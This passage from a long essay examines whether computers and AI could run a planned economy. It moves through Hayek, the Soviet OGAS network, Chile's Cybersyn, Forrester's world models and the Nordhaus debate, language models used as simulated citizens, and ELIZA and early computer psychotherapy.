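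Hayek had in mind facts about particular times and places. A shipper makes his living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, an estate agent knows which flats will be free next month, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Hayek agreed that a committee of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he thought this was only a small part of the knowledge an economy depends on. He also thought planners underestimated how often things change. For example, when one supplier fails to deliver, a factory keeps running because another steps in that day.

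Prices allow people to use such knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and people who use tin economise or switch to substitutes. The makers of the substitutes then adjust as well. Hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce, and they don't need to. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network that lets a producer watch a few dials. Such a network loses a good deal of information, which Cockshott and Cottrell discuss. The price of tin doesn't show whether the shortage will last a week or ten years, which matters to anyone thinking of building a new mine.

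Arguments against planning often treat several difficulties as one, and more computing power helps with some of them much more than others. Lange attributed to Hayek and Robbins the objection that planning requires too much data and too many equations. He was basically right that computers could overcome this objection, but he was too early. A planner with accurate data could now update a huge plan every hour.

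Hayek wrote that knowledge of time and place "cannot enter into statistics", because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality, location and other ways. Computers have weakened this part of his argument, since a database can list every ship's position and empty space without reducing them to one figure for national shipping capacity. Knowledge that people can't put into a report is harder to deal with. A buyer who can tell from the feel of a cloth that it will wear badly may be unable to explain how he knows. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. A faster computer doesn't help if nobody can enter such knowledge into it, though a computer that learns from examples might pick some of it up.

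The manager of the steelworks, by contrast, can state the truth but prefers not to. Later economists, drawing partly on Soviet experience, developed the argument that managers have reasons to mislead planners. Hayek did not make this argument in 1945, although he did write that an economy needs "inducements" that lead people to do desirable things without orders. If a factory reveals that it could produce more, the planners raise its target for next year, so a prudent manager hides some of its capacity. In a market, the steelworks would have to pay for the 10.5 units of coal in its yard, which discourages it from exaggerating its needs. But markets give people other reasons to hide information, for example when a factory dumps waste in a river.

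More computing power solves only part of this problem. A planner can compare one steelworks with fifty others and send an inspector to any that reports an odd figure. Fernández Salguero simulated penalties of this kind and found that exaggerating left firms worse off on average. He cautions that the result applies only to these penalties and this form of exaggeration, not to firms that lie in other ways or agree to lie together. If all the managers pad their figures by a third, no steelworks will stand out in the comparison.

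The same simulation shows how easily a model can assume Hayek's problem away. Fernández Salguero had a planner and two kinds of market run artificial economies of 150 sectors. On a combined measure of losses such as unmet demand, inequality and pollution, the planner averaged about 0.10 and the markets 0.31 and 0.27. But the planner began with the true table of recipes, while the firms in the market did not use it, and about 40% of sectors had no firm. He also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. He says that choices like these favoured the planner and that the result is not evidence that planning works better in reality.

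### The Soviet network

The Soviet Union had a planned economy on which to test these ideas, and Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, was a capable advocate for them. In 1962 he proposed a national computer network for managing the economy, later named OGAS, short for the All-State Automated System. In the introduction to *How Not to Network a Nation*, the historian Benjamin Peters describes its purpose as "saving the entire command economy by a computer network".

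The network was to have three levels, with up to 200 regional centres connecting a main computer centre in Moscow to as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Managers and workers would send in data about production and supplies, which planners in Moscow would use to make and correct their plans. Glushkov also wanted to replace cash with electronic payments, according to the Danny Reviews review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*. John Gilbey, reviewing the book for Times Higher Education in 2016, called the design "multi-tiered and rigidly directed", almost the opposite of the flexible networks that American engineers were then building.

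Glushkov took his plan to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. According to New East Digital Archive, the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, had promised to back it, but neither came to the meeting. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it. Peters, quoted in Danny Reviews, concludes that the committee "neither fully rejected nor approved" the project. Ministries went on installing computers for their own use, and some factories benefited, but nobody connected the computers into the national system Glushkov had wanted.

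Explanations differ for why the Soviet network failed. In *AI won't fix central planning*, the Cosmos Institute, an American organisation that works on AI and human flourishing, blames the cost. It puts the estimate at more than a trillion dollars in today's money and says the authorities did not believe Glushkov's claim that the network would pay for itself several times over. Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, blames fighting between institutions. He rejects technical backwardness as the cause because the Soviet military had working networks. Ministries competed for control of the economy's information, and a common network would have let outsiders see what each ministry had.

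These explanations are fairly compatible. The plan was expensive, and a minister who expected to lose power to the network had good reason to emphasize the cost. Peters is more persuasive about why the leadership never clearly approved or rejected the network, since leaders worried only about money could have refused it. A reviewer at Furtherfield complains that Peters uses the failure to portray the Soviet Union as hopelessly corrupt and pays too little attention to how advanced its early cybernetics was. That may be a fair point about Glushkov's work, but a good design would not have removed the ministries' reasons for resisting the network.

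Nobody built OGAS, so its history can't show whether a computer could have planned the Soviet economy. It does suggest that misreporting extends beyond factory managers to the people at the top of a planned economy, who also gain from keeping information to themselves. The planners needed their consent to collect it.

### Cybersyn in Chile

Chile's government tried a much smaller project and got further. Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in 1970, and by the end of 1971 the state had taken over more than a hundred companies. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development corporation, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. Beer arrived that November, and their project became known as Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". The historian Eden Medina tells its story in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

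The team could use only one large computer, so it connected factories to Santiago by telex, a network of machines that send typed messages over wires. Each factory was supposed to send a few figures a day, such as output, stocks of raw materials and the number of absent workers, and operators in Santiago would enter them in the computer.

Beer converted the figures into ratios so that managers could compare a cement works with a textile mill. Suppose a mill weaves 60 rolls of cloth a day. It could weave 80 with its present staff and equipment, and 100 if someone invested in removing the bottlenecks. Its productivity is 60/80, or 0.75, and its overall performance is 60/100, or 0.6. A program called Cyberstride tracked each ratio. When a ratio changed, the program estimated how likely the change was to be random noise, a single odd reading, a lasting jump or the start of a trend.

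If the change looked serious, an alert went to the factory's manager, who had a set time to fix the problem. The alert went to the committee for that industry, and then to the level above, only if the problem continued. Fernández Salguero, drawing on Medina, describes Cybersyn as a feedback system in which many sites collected data, selected problems went up the hierarchy and people made the decisions. The designers meant to leave ordinary decisions to the person on the spot, and in that respect they were closer to Hayek. They were not trying to solve Lange's equations or set prices.

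The most famous part of Cybersyn was its operations room in Santiago, which was hexagonal and had seven white swivel chairs. Officials could change the slides shown on the walls by pressing buttons in the armrests. Designers had drawn the slides by hand, so the room was far less automatic than it looked. The team had a prototype ready around the end of 1972, but the government never managed the economy from it.

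The telex network proved more useful than the operations room. In October 1972 a strike by truck owners against the government threatened supplies of food and fuel in a country more than 4,000 kilometres long. Officials used the telex machines to find out what was running short and where, and to direct the trucks they still had. The network carried around 2,000 messages a day, according to Medina. Beer later reported that a senior minister thought the government would have collapsed without it.

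Beer was not a neutral witness, and the strike ended only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The telex network probably helped the government last until then, but mostly because people read messages and telephoned drivers. The statistical program contributed little. The episode is good evidence that fast communication helps in an emergency, but it does little to show that a computer could run an economy.

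Cybersyn never did most of what people now associate with it. By Medina's figures, only about a quarter of the nationalised companies had joined it to any extent by May 1973. The government did not use Cybersyn's economic simulator to make policy. Beer had wanted workers to help decide what to measure, but they had little part in it. The system also did nothing about inflation, which was running at hundreds of per cent a year, or about the loss of foreign credit. The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, and the project ended. Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* treats Cybersyn as Lange's idea put into practice, which overstates both what it aimed to do and what it achieved.

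Critics at the time made a similar mistake. In January 1973 the British newspaper *The Observer* reported that a computer was running Chile, and Chilean opposition magazines warned that the government was using a machine to control the population. Herbert Grosch, an American computer scientist, wrote to *New Scientist* that the idea was repellent and that the Chileans couldn't possibly have built such a system so quickly. He was largely right about how much they had built.

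Beer answered in a public lecture that February that no organisation can survive with only centralisation or only decentralisation, so people were wrong to treat the first as oppression and the second as freedom. A factory that has to ask permission for everything can't deal with a broken machine, while factories that ignore one another will run out of parts. He argued that Cybersyn protected the factory's freedom by filtering out the daily detail that a minister didn't need.

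This is a fair description of what Beer intended. But the protection depended on rules about who received an alert and how long the manager had to respond, and a later government could have changed those rules without buying new equipment. With the response time cut to zero, a ministry could use the same telex lines to watch every factory all day. In April 1973 Beer warned his Chilean colleagues that the tools could become instruments of oppression if officials adopted them separately and left the old organisation in place.

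### Could AI collect dispersed knowledge?

Cybersyn's factories sent a handful of numbers a day. Companies now record individual sales, deliveries and customer calls, and AI systems can learn from these records. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that sufficiently powerful AI would undermine Hayek's case for decentralisation by turning local knowledge into something people can store and copy, and by greatly increasing how much information one decision-maker can handle. By "sufficiently powerful" they mean AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do, so their conclusion depends on a very large assumption.

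They set out the argument in a model of a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, each running something like a café. Everyone decides how much effort to put in before bargaining over the profits. Suppose first that only the local manager can know her neighbourhood's tastes. The firm then does better if she owns her café. She could earn a living from it even if bargaining broke down, which gives her a larger share of the profits and a reason to learn more about her customers. Headquarters gains nothing by owning ovens that it can't use well without her. This case is a precise version of Hayek's conclusion.

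If AI lets headquarters acquire her knowledge as well, the comparison changes. Let v be the value of a little more effort from her when she works with headquarters using only her own café. If headquarters owns both cafés and coordinates them, the value rises to λv. If she owns her café, she can get a fraction α of v by working alone. The parts of her reward that depend on who owns the café are

central ownership: λv/6

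local ownership: v/6 + αv/2

The fractions come from the Shapley value, a rule for dividing gains that averages what each party adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α

and it always gives headquarters a stronger incentive too. If she could get 20% of the value alone, central ownership is better whenever coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. It may also be better below that figure, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

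The other part of their argument concerns capacity. If there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and the same 20%, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 12 if headquarters can handle 10 cafés, but only by about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. A large increase in processing power can therefore make central control worthwhile even if the managers' knowledge stays the same.

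The managers in this model may hold back effort, but they never send headquarters a false report. Whether AI would reduce lying as well depends on where it gets its data. A till records sales automatically, so a café manager can't easily exaggerate what she sold. But she still has to tell headquarters how many staff her café needs, and she has the same reason to inflate that number as the steelworks manager had.

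Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in retailing. In the 1980s a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite, and managers there decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. These changes fit their argument, but most of them happened long before today's AI, and big retailers also grew for other reasons, such as cheap imports and their power over suppliers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

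Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that planning inside a company works only because markets outside it generate prices. Walmart can compare two suppliers of milk because both quote a price, and it can tell that its plan is failing when customers shop elsewhere. A government that owned all the shops and dairies could do neither. Mises made this argument in 1920, and evidence about planning at company headquarters doesn't refute it.

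Avi Goldfarb, an economist who commented on the paper for the same volume, doubts that AI must favour centralization even inside firms. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he argues that headquarters holds much of the knowledge that is hard to write down, such as knowledge of marketing and supply chains, while the local café often just follows the franchise manual. AI could give the café owner the forecasting and stock control that only a large company used to have, so she might not need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this in their model, but they expect coordination to matter more where businesses depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb also says he has "quibbles" with the leap from their model to conclusions about socialism.

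Which of them is right may depend on who controls the AI. Goldfarb expects it to spread as quickly as personal computers and the internet did, especially if several companies compete. But his example of small traders who sell through Amazon shows that a formally independent business can still depend on a company that sets the fees and decides who appears first in a search.

The Cosmos Institute raises the deeper objection that some of the knowledge planners need does not exist yet. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 even though the company's market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People did not know they wanted one until they could buy it, so even an AI system with perfect records of everything consumers had said and done before 1979 would have lacked this knowledge.

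The Walkman is a slightly awkward example because one man at the top of a large company overruled everybody below him, and a central planner could take the same kind of gamble. The market's advantage is that many people can gamble without one another's permission, and buyers can put the ones who are wrong out of business. A planner could imitate some of this by funding rival teams and letting most of them fail, but officials who have backed a product are often reluctant to cancel it. A reader commented that the Cosmos Institute essay's arguments rule out total central planning but not an economy much more centralised than today's, which is what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict.

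They do expect some decisions to stay local. A signal takes about 4 to 21 minutes to reach Mars, and the reply takes as long, so a rover there has to steer itself. They also think people may insist on a human judge or pilot even when a machine would do as well, but they worry that such cases could cover a shrinking share of the economy. Firms that know more than anyone else would have an advantage like that of Dubarle's state, the best-informed player. They could use their wealth to lobby governments and use their AI systems to influence what people read. If employers no longer paid for knowledge, people might spend less time acquiring it, and so become less able to judge what the firms or the government were doing.

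## Simulating cities and the world to guide policy: Forrester's models

Jay Forrester, an engineer who had become a professor of management at MIT, wanted lawmakers to test laws on a computer before passing them. He had designed air defence systems, and from 1956 he applied the theory of feedback to companies, then cities and finally the whole world. In October 1970 he explained his approach to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He claimed in the published version, *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971), that "the human mind is not adapted to interpreting how social systems behave".

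Forrester's starting point was that everyone already uses models. People think about a city using some ideas about how its parts affect one another. These mental models are vague and shift during a conversation, and two people who agree on a policy may be picturing different cities. Forrester thought that people were usually right about the individual parts. A manager, for example, knows what he does when orders fall, and why. But people go wrong when they try to work out what happens once all the parts interact, which a computer can do without error.

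Where Hayek thought that planners lacked the facts, Forrester thought that governments mostly had enough of them and couldn't see what followed.

Forrester's evidence came from consulting. He would ask the managers of a troubled company what they were doing to fix its problems, put their policies into a model, and often find that the policies were enough to cause the problems. This is suggestive, but he gave no count of successes and failures, and a model may reproduce a company's decline for the wrong reason. Later experiments support his modest claim about the mind. John Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, and his colleagues found that even well-educated people often misjudge how the water level in a bathtub will change when they know how fast water is flowing in and out.

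### How such a model works

Forrester called his method system dynamics. Its models have stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and flows, which change them. The water in a glass is a stock and the water coming from the tap is a flow. In an interview with the Dutch journalist Willem Oltmans in *On Growth* (1974), Forrester pointed out that the water also controls the tap, because whoever is filling the glass turns the tap off as the level rises. This is negative feedback, in which a change sets off a response that counteracts it. With positive feedback, the response adds to the change, as when factories make the machines for more factories.

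Delays cause much of the trouble. If the tap is at the far end of a long hose, the glass overflows before the water stops. Hayes (2012) describes how Forrester similarly attributed waves of hiring and layoffs to managers who responded too late or too strongly to changes in sales.

An imaginary city, far simpler than any of Forrester's, shows how a policy can help at first and harm later. It has 100,000 workers, homes for 110,000 and jobs for 90,000. The 10,000 empty places in its homes attract newcomers, and its 10,000 unemployed workers are a reason to leave. Suppose that

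net arrivals per year = ¼ × (empty places) − ¼ × (unemployed workers)

The two effects cancel out, so the population is steady. The city then spends two years building homes for another 20,000 workers, which employs 8,000 builders. When the homes are finished, the builders are out of work, and the homes stand on land where firms used to employ 4,000 people.

| Year | Workers | Places in homes | Jobs | Unemployed |
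|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 98,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 102,000 | 110,000 | 98,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 103,000 | 130,000 | 86,000 | 17,000 |
| 4 | 105,500 | 130,000 | 86,000 | 19,500 |
| Eventually | 108,000 | 130,000 | 86,000 | 22,000 |

A mayor running for re-election in year 2 could point to a success. By year 3, unemployment is well above its starting level, and it keeps rising as people move into the new homes.

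But the harm depends on assuming that the homes displace employers and that newcomers bring no jobs. Suppose instead that the city builds on vacant land, and that every extra worker adds 0.9 of a job by spending wages in local shops or by attracting firms. The computer can calculate this case just as well. The population settles at about 118,000 and unemployment at 10% of the workforce, the same rate as before the programme, with 18,000 more workers housed.

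### What Forrester concluded about cities

Forrester built his city model with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston who came to MIT in 1968, and published it in 1969 as *Urban Dynamics*. He used it to test four common remedies for a depressed city: creating jobs (for example by bussing the unemployed to the suburbs), training, federal subsidies and low-cost housing. By his account, all four ranged from useless to harmful by almost any measure, including the long-run condition of the city's poor.

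Forrester was most critical of low-cost housing. He argued that as buildings age, factories employ fewer people while houses hold more. Cheap homes attract poor families until there are far more workers than jobs, and the standard of living falls until nobody else wants to come. The area is then too poor to maintain its houses, so owners abandon some while the rest are overcrowded. In his view, more cheap housing makes this worse by attracting more poor people and taking land that employers could have used. He therefore wanted cities to reduce their ageing housing and give the land to industry. He intended the resulting housing shortage to stop too many newcomers from arriving and undoing the recovery.

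The result rests largely on how he modelled migration. The model covered a fixed area of land and treated the rest of the country as an unlimited source and destination of people, who moved until the city was about as attractive as everywhere else. If that is right, his own remedy can't make the city much better than other places either. It mainly trades plentiful housing for plentiful jobs. Forrester insisted that a city could do this without driving out its residents. The model included the city's recovery but didn't track what happened to the families who would have moved in and now couldn't.

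### What he projected for the world

In June 1970 Forrester attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, a private group of scientists, businessmen and officials worried about the planet's future. He sketched a model of the world on the flight home. His 1971 book *World Dynamics* presented a refined version, World2, which had five stocks: population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution. He ran the model from 1900 to 2100 and introduced various changes in the simulated year 1970.

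| Change in 1970 | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| None | Quality of life peaks in the 1950s; dwindling resources choke industry, and population declines gradually after about 2020 |
| Resource use 75% lower | A pollution crisis; population peaks in 2030 and falls to one-sixth of that within 20 years |
| Investment 20% higher | A pollution crisis before resources run short |
| Investment 20% higher, births halved | Quality of life rises for 30 years, then the pollution crisis comes at about the same time |
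| Investment 40% lower, births, and pollution from a given level of industry, halved, resource use 75% lower, food production 20% lower | Population is stable and quality of life rises by about 50% |

(Forrester applied these percentages to "normal" rates, which the rest of the model then pushed up or down.)

The second run is the most striking because saving resources leads to a worse disaster than wasting them. This happens because resource shortages no longer restrain industry and Forrester assumed that pollution kills on a large scale. In the model, the death rate doubles if pollution reaches 20 times its 1970 level and rises tenfold at 60 times. Nobody had observed the whole world at either level, so he had to guess how deaths would rise with pollution. He also treated rich and poor countries as one, gave the world a fixed stock of resources, and counted scientific knowledge as part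 of capital, so it did not grow by itself.

Forrester checked World2 against history from 1900 to 1970, but he had adjusted the model to reproduce the conditions of 1970. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for the model's projections after 1970.

A team under his former student Dennis Meadows expanded the model for the Club of Rome and published *The Limits to Growth* in March 1972. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) describes how the publisher hired a public relations firm and launched the book before 250 guests at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. The detailed account of the new model was still unpublished, though Forrester said several research groups had a draft that spring.

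### Nordhaus's attack and Forrester's reply

William Nordhaus, a young economist at Yale, reviewed *World Dynamics* in 1973 under the title "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data". He counted 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships in the model and wrote, "Not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies" (quoted in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems*, 2018).

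Nordhaus made three main complaints, which he also set out for Oltmans. Forrester assumed that population grows faster as people become richer, although almost every study had found the opposite. He left out technical progress, although output per unit of input had been rising by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century. He also left out prices, so when a metal ran short in the model, nobody paid more for it, recycled it or looked for a substitute. Nordhaus changed the assumptions in a simplified version of the model. If population stayed level or fell slightly, this version produced greater affluence than the world had ever seen.

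Forrester answered that "every point rests on gross error by the reviewer". The full reply, *The debate on World dynamics* (Forrester, Low and Mass, 1974), argued mainly about population. It said that Nordhaus had taken one equation, which relates births to material living standards when everything else stays fixed, and compared it with countries where everything else was changing too. Suppose a model assumes that doubling income adds 0.2 percentage points to population growth and that doubling crowding subtracts 0.6. In a country where both double, growth falls by 0.4 points. A graph of growth against income will slope downwards, even though the model assumes that income by itself raises growth. When Forrester ran the whole model, its birth rates fell with rising income roughly as the real ones had.

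Forrester was right that Nordhaus's comparison did not refute the equation, but a rough match from a model with so many adjustable curves doesn't confirm it. Birth rates fell even in prosperous countries with plenty of room, such as Canada and Australia, which should not have happened if crowding and pollution explained low birth rates.

Forrester's answer on technology was weaker. He pointed to a passage in the book that counts research as capital, because both build on themselves, decay and raise output. Under this approach, knowledge grows only when investment does. A better engine also goes into the same stock of capital as a second copy of the old one, and that stock adds to pollution. Forrester replied to the criticism about prices by saying that they determine who gets a scarce resource but can't put more of it in the ground. Prices can't change the total, but a high price also leads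 people to search for new deposits and to do without the resource. He said the model covered the use of poorer ores by making extraction more costly as resources declined.

The basic run has done badly as a forecast. Nordhaus, quoted in Keen (2020), mocked Forrester's prediction that the world's material standard of living "will peak in 1990 and then decline". Average incomes are now far above their 1990 level, and the population is still growing. Forrester could say that he was showing how the system tends to behave, not predicting dates, and limits could still appear later. But a reader who relied on the dates in 1971 would have been badly misled.

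### The Sussex reruns

The Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex had access to the equations and reran the models under different assumptions. Adding continuing technical progress to every part of the model had the effect of "indefinitely postponing the catastrophes". The unit's book came out in 1973 as *Thinking about the Future* and abroad as *Models of Doom*. *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025) gives a hostile history of the exercise but quotes both sides at length.

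If output grows by 3% a year and pollution per unit of output falls by 3% a year, total pollution hardly changes. To keep this up for a century, pollution per unit of output must fall by about 95%. The MIT team replied that a model given "exponential technologies" would unsurprisingly show that exponential growth was possible. They saw technology as costly, delayed and dependent on political choices, and denied that it would arrive by itself whenever the world needed it.

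Neither side had the data to settle this. The Sussex researchers complained that, without firm evidence on how pollution affects farming and industry, any relationship in the model was arbitrary. The rates of progress they assumed could be criticized for the same reason, and they admitted that some of their changes might look over-optimistic. One of their examples was nuclear fusion. They thought it reasonable to expect cheap and almost inexhaustible energy from it within 30 years, but that energy still hasn't arrived.

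The reruns established that the collapse followed from particular assumptions about technology and not from growth on a finite planet alone. They also support Forrester's earlier claim that explicit assumptions would let critics see exactly what they disagreed about.

### Informing a decision or replacing it

A model informs a decision when the people responsible can see and change its assumptions and weigh its results against what it leaves out, but it replaces the decision when they adopt a policy because the computer produced it. Forrester's statements support both uses. He said that a model is only as good as the expertise behind it, and he invited others to publish rival models in the same detail. But he also wrote, in the preface that Hecox quotes, that World2 was the model he "should use for recommending actions", and some of those recommendations were drastic. He warned against acting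 on "short-term humanitarian impulses" and suggested that poor countries might be unwise to industrialise on Western lines.

Nordhaus thought Forrester was wrong to present guesses as results. He told Oltmans that nobody would listen to a man who simply announced that everyone would be dead in a hundred years, but that the computer "lends a dignity" to the same statement. Martin Shubik, another Yale economist, doubted that acceptance by top decision-makers could validate a model. Even a defender of Forrester conceded that such questions "are not decided by authority" in a letter headed *World Modeling*, now in the Computer History Museum's archive.

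Christopher Freeman, who led the Sussex unit, objected that every study of a social system contains values, and that the "apparent detached neutrality of a computer model is as illusory as it is persuasive". His colleague Marie Jahoda worried that predictions could influence events, because talk of doom might paralyse the governments that could prevent it.

Weizenbaum objected to how Forrester ranked kinds of thought. Forrester had told Congress that until recently people could estimate how societies behave only by "contemplation, discussion, argument, and guesswork". In *Computer Power and Human Reason* Weizenbaum pointed out that this dismisses the thought of Plato, Hume and Gandhi. He feared that the computer's authority would hide the choices made by the person who wrote the program. Forrester's claim that computer models had "totally eliminated" uncertainty about how a system's parts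 interact illustrates this danger. Forrester meant only that the computer correctly traces the consequences of given assumptions, but a congressman could easily have thought he meant that the conclusions were certain.

Some of the hidden choices are moral. Forrester's "quality of life" was a single index that combined food, material goods, crowding and pollution. A simulation cannot discover how much crowding a family should accept for a higher income, so *The World Model Controversy* (2005) treats the dispute as one about values and principles as well as facts.

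Hidden choices are harder to find in a large model. Nordhaus preferred models of one or two equations because he could understand them. When he returned to the debate twenty years later, he wrote that nobody had fully understood how the *Limits* model behaved, "either authors or critics" (Nordhaus 1992).

### Language models as simulated publics

Some researchers now replace Forrester's equations with language models that play the part of individual citizens. In *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior and Inform Public Health Policy?* (2025), Hou and colleagues used 100 such agents to study vaccine hesitancy. They gave the agents ages, incomes and other characteristics based on census data, connected them in a social network, supplied them with news about the disease, and tested public health measures on them. They also had to adjust the agents' initial attitudes to bring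 them closer to those of real people. Some language models reproduced aspects of human behaviour, but agents also gave answers that didn't fit their assigned characteristics. Hou and colleagues said that nobody should treat the results as policy guidance.

Peng and colleagues ran a broader test of accuracy in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025). They made a "digital twin" of each member of an American panel by giving a language model detailed information about that person. In 19 studies, they put the same new questions to the people and their twins. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but models given only basic demographic facts did just as well. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.2. If most people rate a proposal at about four out of five, a program that always answers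 "four" will be close nearly every time but won't show who objects. The twins did worse on political questions than on social ones, and were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views.

Those are serious weaknesses for a government that wants to know whom a policy will hurt. Forrester's best defence of computer models, that people can inspect their assumptions, also doesn't apply to language models. Anyone who doubted his curve for deaths from pollution could look it up and try another, as the Sussex team did with his assumptions about technology. A language model has no such curve to inspect, and if its simulated voters accept a new tax, an official has to ask real people to check whether they would.

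## The computer as psychotherapist

Weizenbaum's objection to computer decisions began with how people reacted to ELIZA, a program he wrote between 1964 and 1966 that held typed conversations in ordinary English. Some psychiatrists saw it as a first step towards automatic therapy. Weizenbaum feared that handing work to computers changes how people see themselves. If it does, the change should be easiest to find in computer therapy, because patients confide in the machine directly, while a city's residents may never see the model its planners use.

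### How ELIZA worked

Weizenbaum (1966) set out to explain his program ELIZA so plainly that a reader would think "I could have written that". ELIZA contained no knowledge of therapy. It followed a script, a list of keywords with rules attached, and people had written scripts in Welsh and German as well as English. The famous script imitated a therapist who followed the American psychologist Carl Rogers. Rogerian therapists give little advice and mostly reflect a client's words back.

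One sentence in the published sample conversation is "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA dealt with it in four steps.

1. It scanned the sentence from left to right for keywords. "Well" wasn't one, so when the program reached the comma, it threw away everything before it. (If it had already found a keyword, it would have thrown away everything after the comma.)
2. It found the keyword "my" and swapped the first person for the second, which gave "your boyfriend made you come here".
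3. It tried the decomposition rules attached to "my", starting with the most specific. One looked for a relative, such as a mother or father, and failed. The last was (0 YOUR 0), in which 0 stands for any number of words. This rule split the sentence into the words before "your" (there were none), the word "your" and the words after it.
4. It applied a reassembly rule, YOUR 3, which means "print 'your' and then the third part". The reply was "Your boyfriend made you come here."

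ELIZA needs no information about what a boyfriend is to do any of this. If the user had typed "my toaster made me come here", it could have replied "Your toaster made you come here".

Keywords also had ranks. When a sentence contained more than one keyword, the program used the highest-ranked, and in the therapist's script "computer" outranked almost every other keyword. If a user had typed "I think my computer hates my mother", ELIZA would have responded with a question about computers rather than the mother.

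If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed an empty remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier. Near the end of the sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program had stored her earlier sentence because it contained "my" and reused it when it found no keyword, but the question looks like the insight of an attentive therapist.

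Weizenbaum had his program play a therapist because therapists can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient says she went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", she assumes that he knows about boats and has a reason for asking. This assumption helps her feel that someone is listening.

### How people responded

In Weizenbaum's best-known story, his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested saving people's conversations so he could read them later, they accused him of wanting to spy on them. His daughters were less impressed. One of them, Sharon, recalls in Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* that they used to try to trip the program up, and that it was a little creepy because it kept turning everything back to them.

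Weizenbaum concluded that brief use of a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His stories don't support such a strong conclusion. Ranisch and Meier (2026) point out in *The Potential Harms of AI Psychotherapy* that he never properly tested ELIZA's effect on patients. The secretary's wish for privacy also doesn't show that she thought the program understood her. Most people would object if someone read their diary over their shoulder, and the person watching her was her boss.

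### Colby's case for a computer therapist

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford who knew Weizenbaum, had been working on a program that really was meant for patients. In *A computer method of psychotherapy* (February 1966), Colby, Watt and Gilbert announced that it could conduct a therapeutic dialogue. They admitted that it needed more work before doctors could use it, but they thought a single system could handle "several hundred patients an hour", because time-sharing had recently made it possible for many people at separate terminals to use one computer at once. A therapist who sees 30 patients a week would need ten weeks to see 300. They wrote that the therapist would help to design and run the system, and so "would not be replaced" but would become much more efficient, in a passage quoted in *Can A.I. Treat Mental Illness* (2023).

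Computer therapy also appealed because it could be cheap. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of terminals, like telephone booths, where anyone could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars a session.

Colby believed that the need for mental health care "will always outstrip the manpower". He called Weizenbaum's objections "pseudo-moralizing" and thought it would be immoral to give up a technology that could help people no therapist would ever see. In 1967 he argued that hospitals, not computers, were dehumanising patients by herding them together in thousands, and that computers offered a chance to treat them as individuals again.

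This is a good answer to anyone who compares a computer with an excellent therapist and forgets how few people have one. A shortage of therapists makes an effective treatment more valuable, but it doesn't show that a particular program is effective, and in 1966 Colby had very little evidence that his was.

### Weizenbaum and McCarthy on what counts as a cure

Colby's paper disturbed Weizenbaum most by describing the human therapist as "an information processor and decision maker" who follows rules. If this description is right, a patient loses nothing important when a computer replaces the therapist, as long as the computer follows the rules equally well.

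By 1976 Weizenbaum was arguing with McCarthy rather than Colby. McCarthy couldn't see what was wrong with computer therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders, and he asked "at what price to the patient" and to the surgeon. He accepted that professionals need some distance from the people they treat, since a surgeon couldn't otherwise cut into living flesh. But he thought nobody should put a patient in a situation that encourages him to regard himself as a mere object, and he feared that computer therapy necessarily did so. He also expected it to spread an image of what it means to be human that would do too much harm to human culture.

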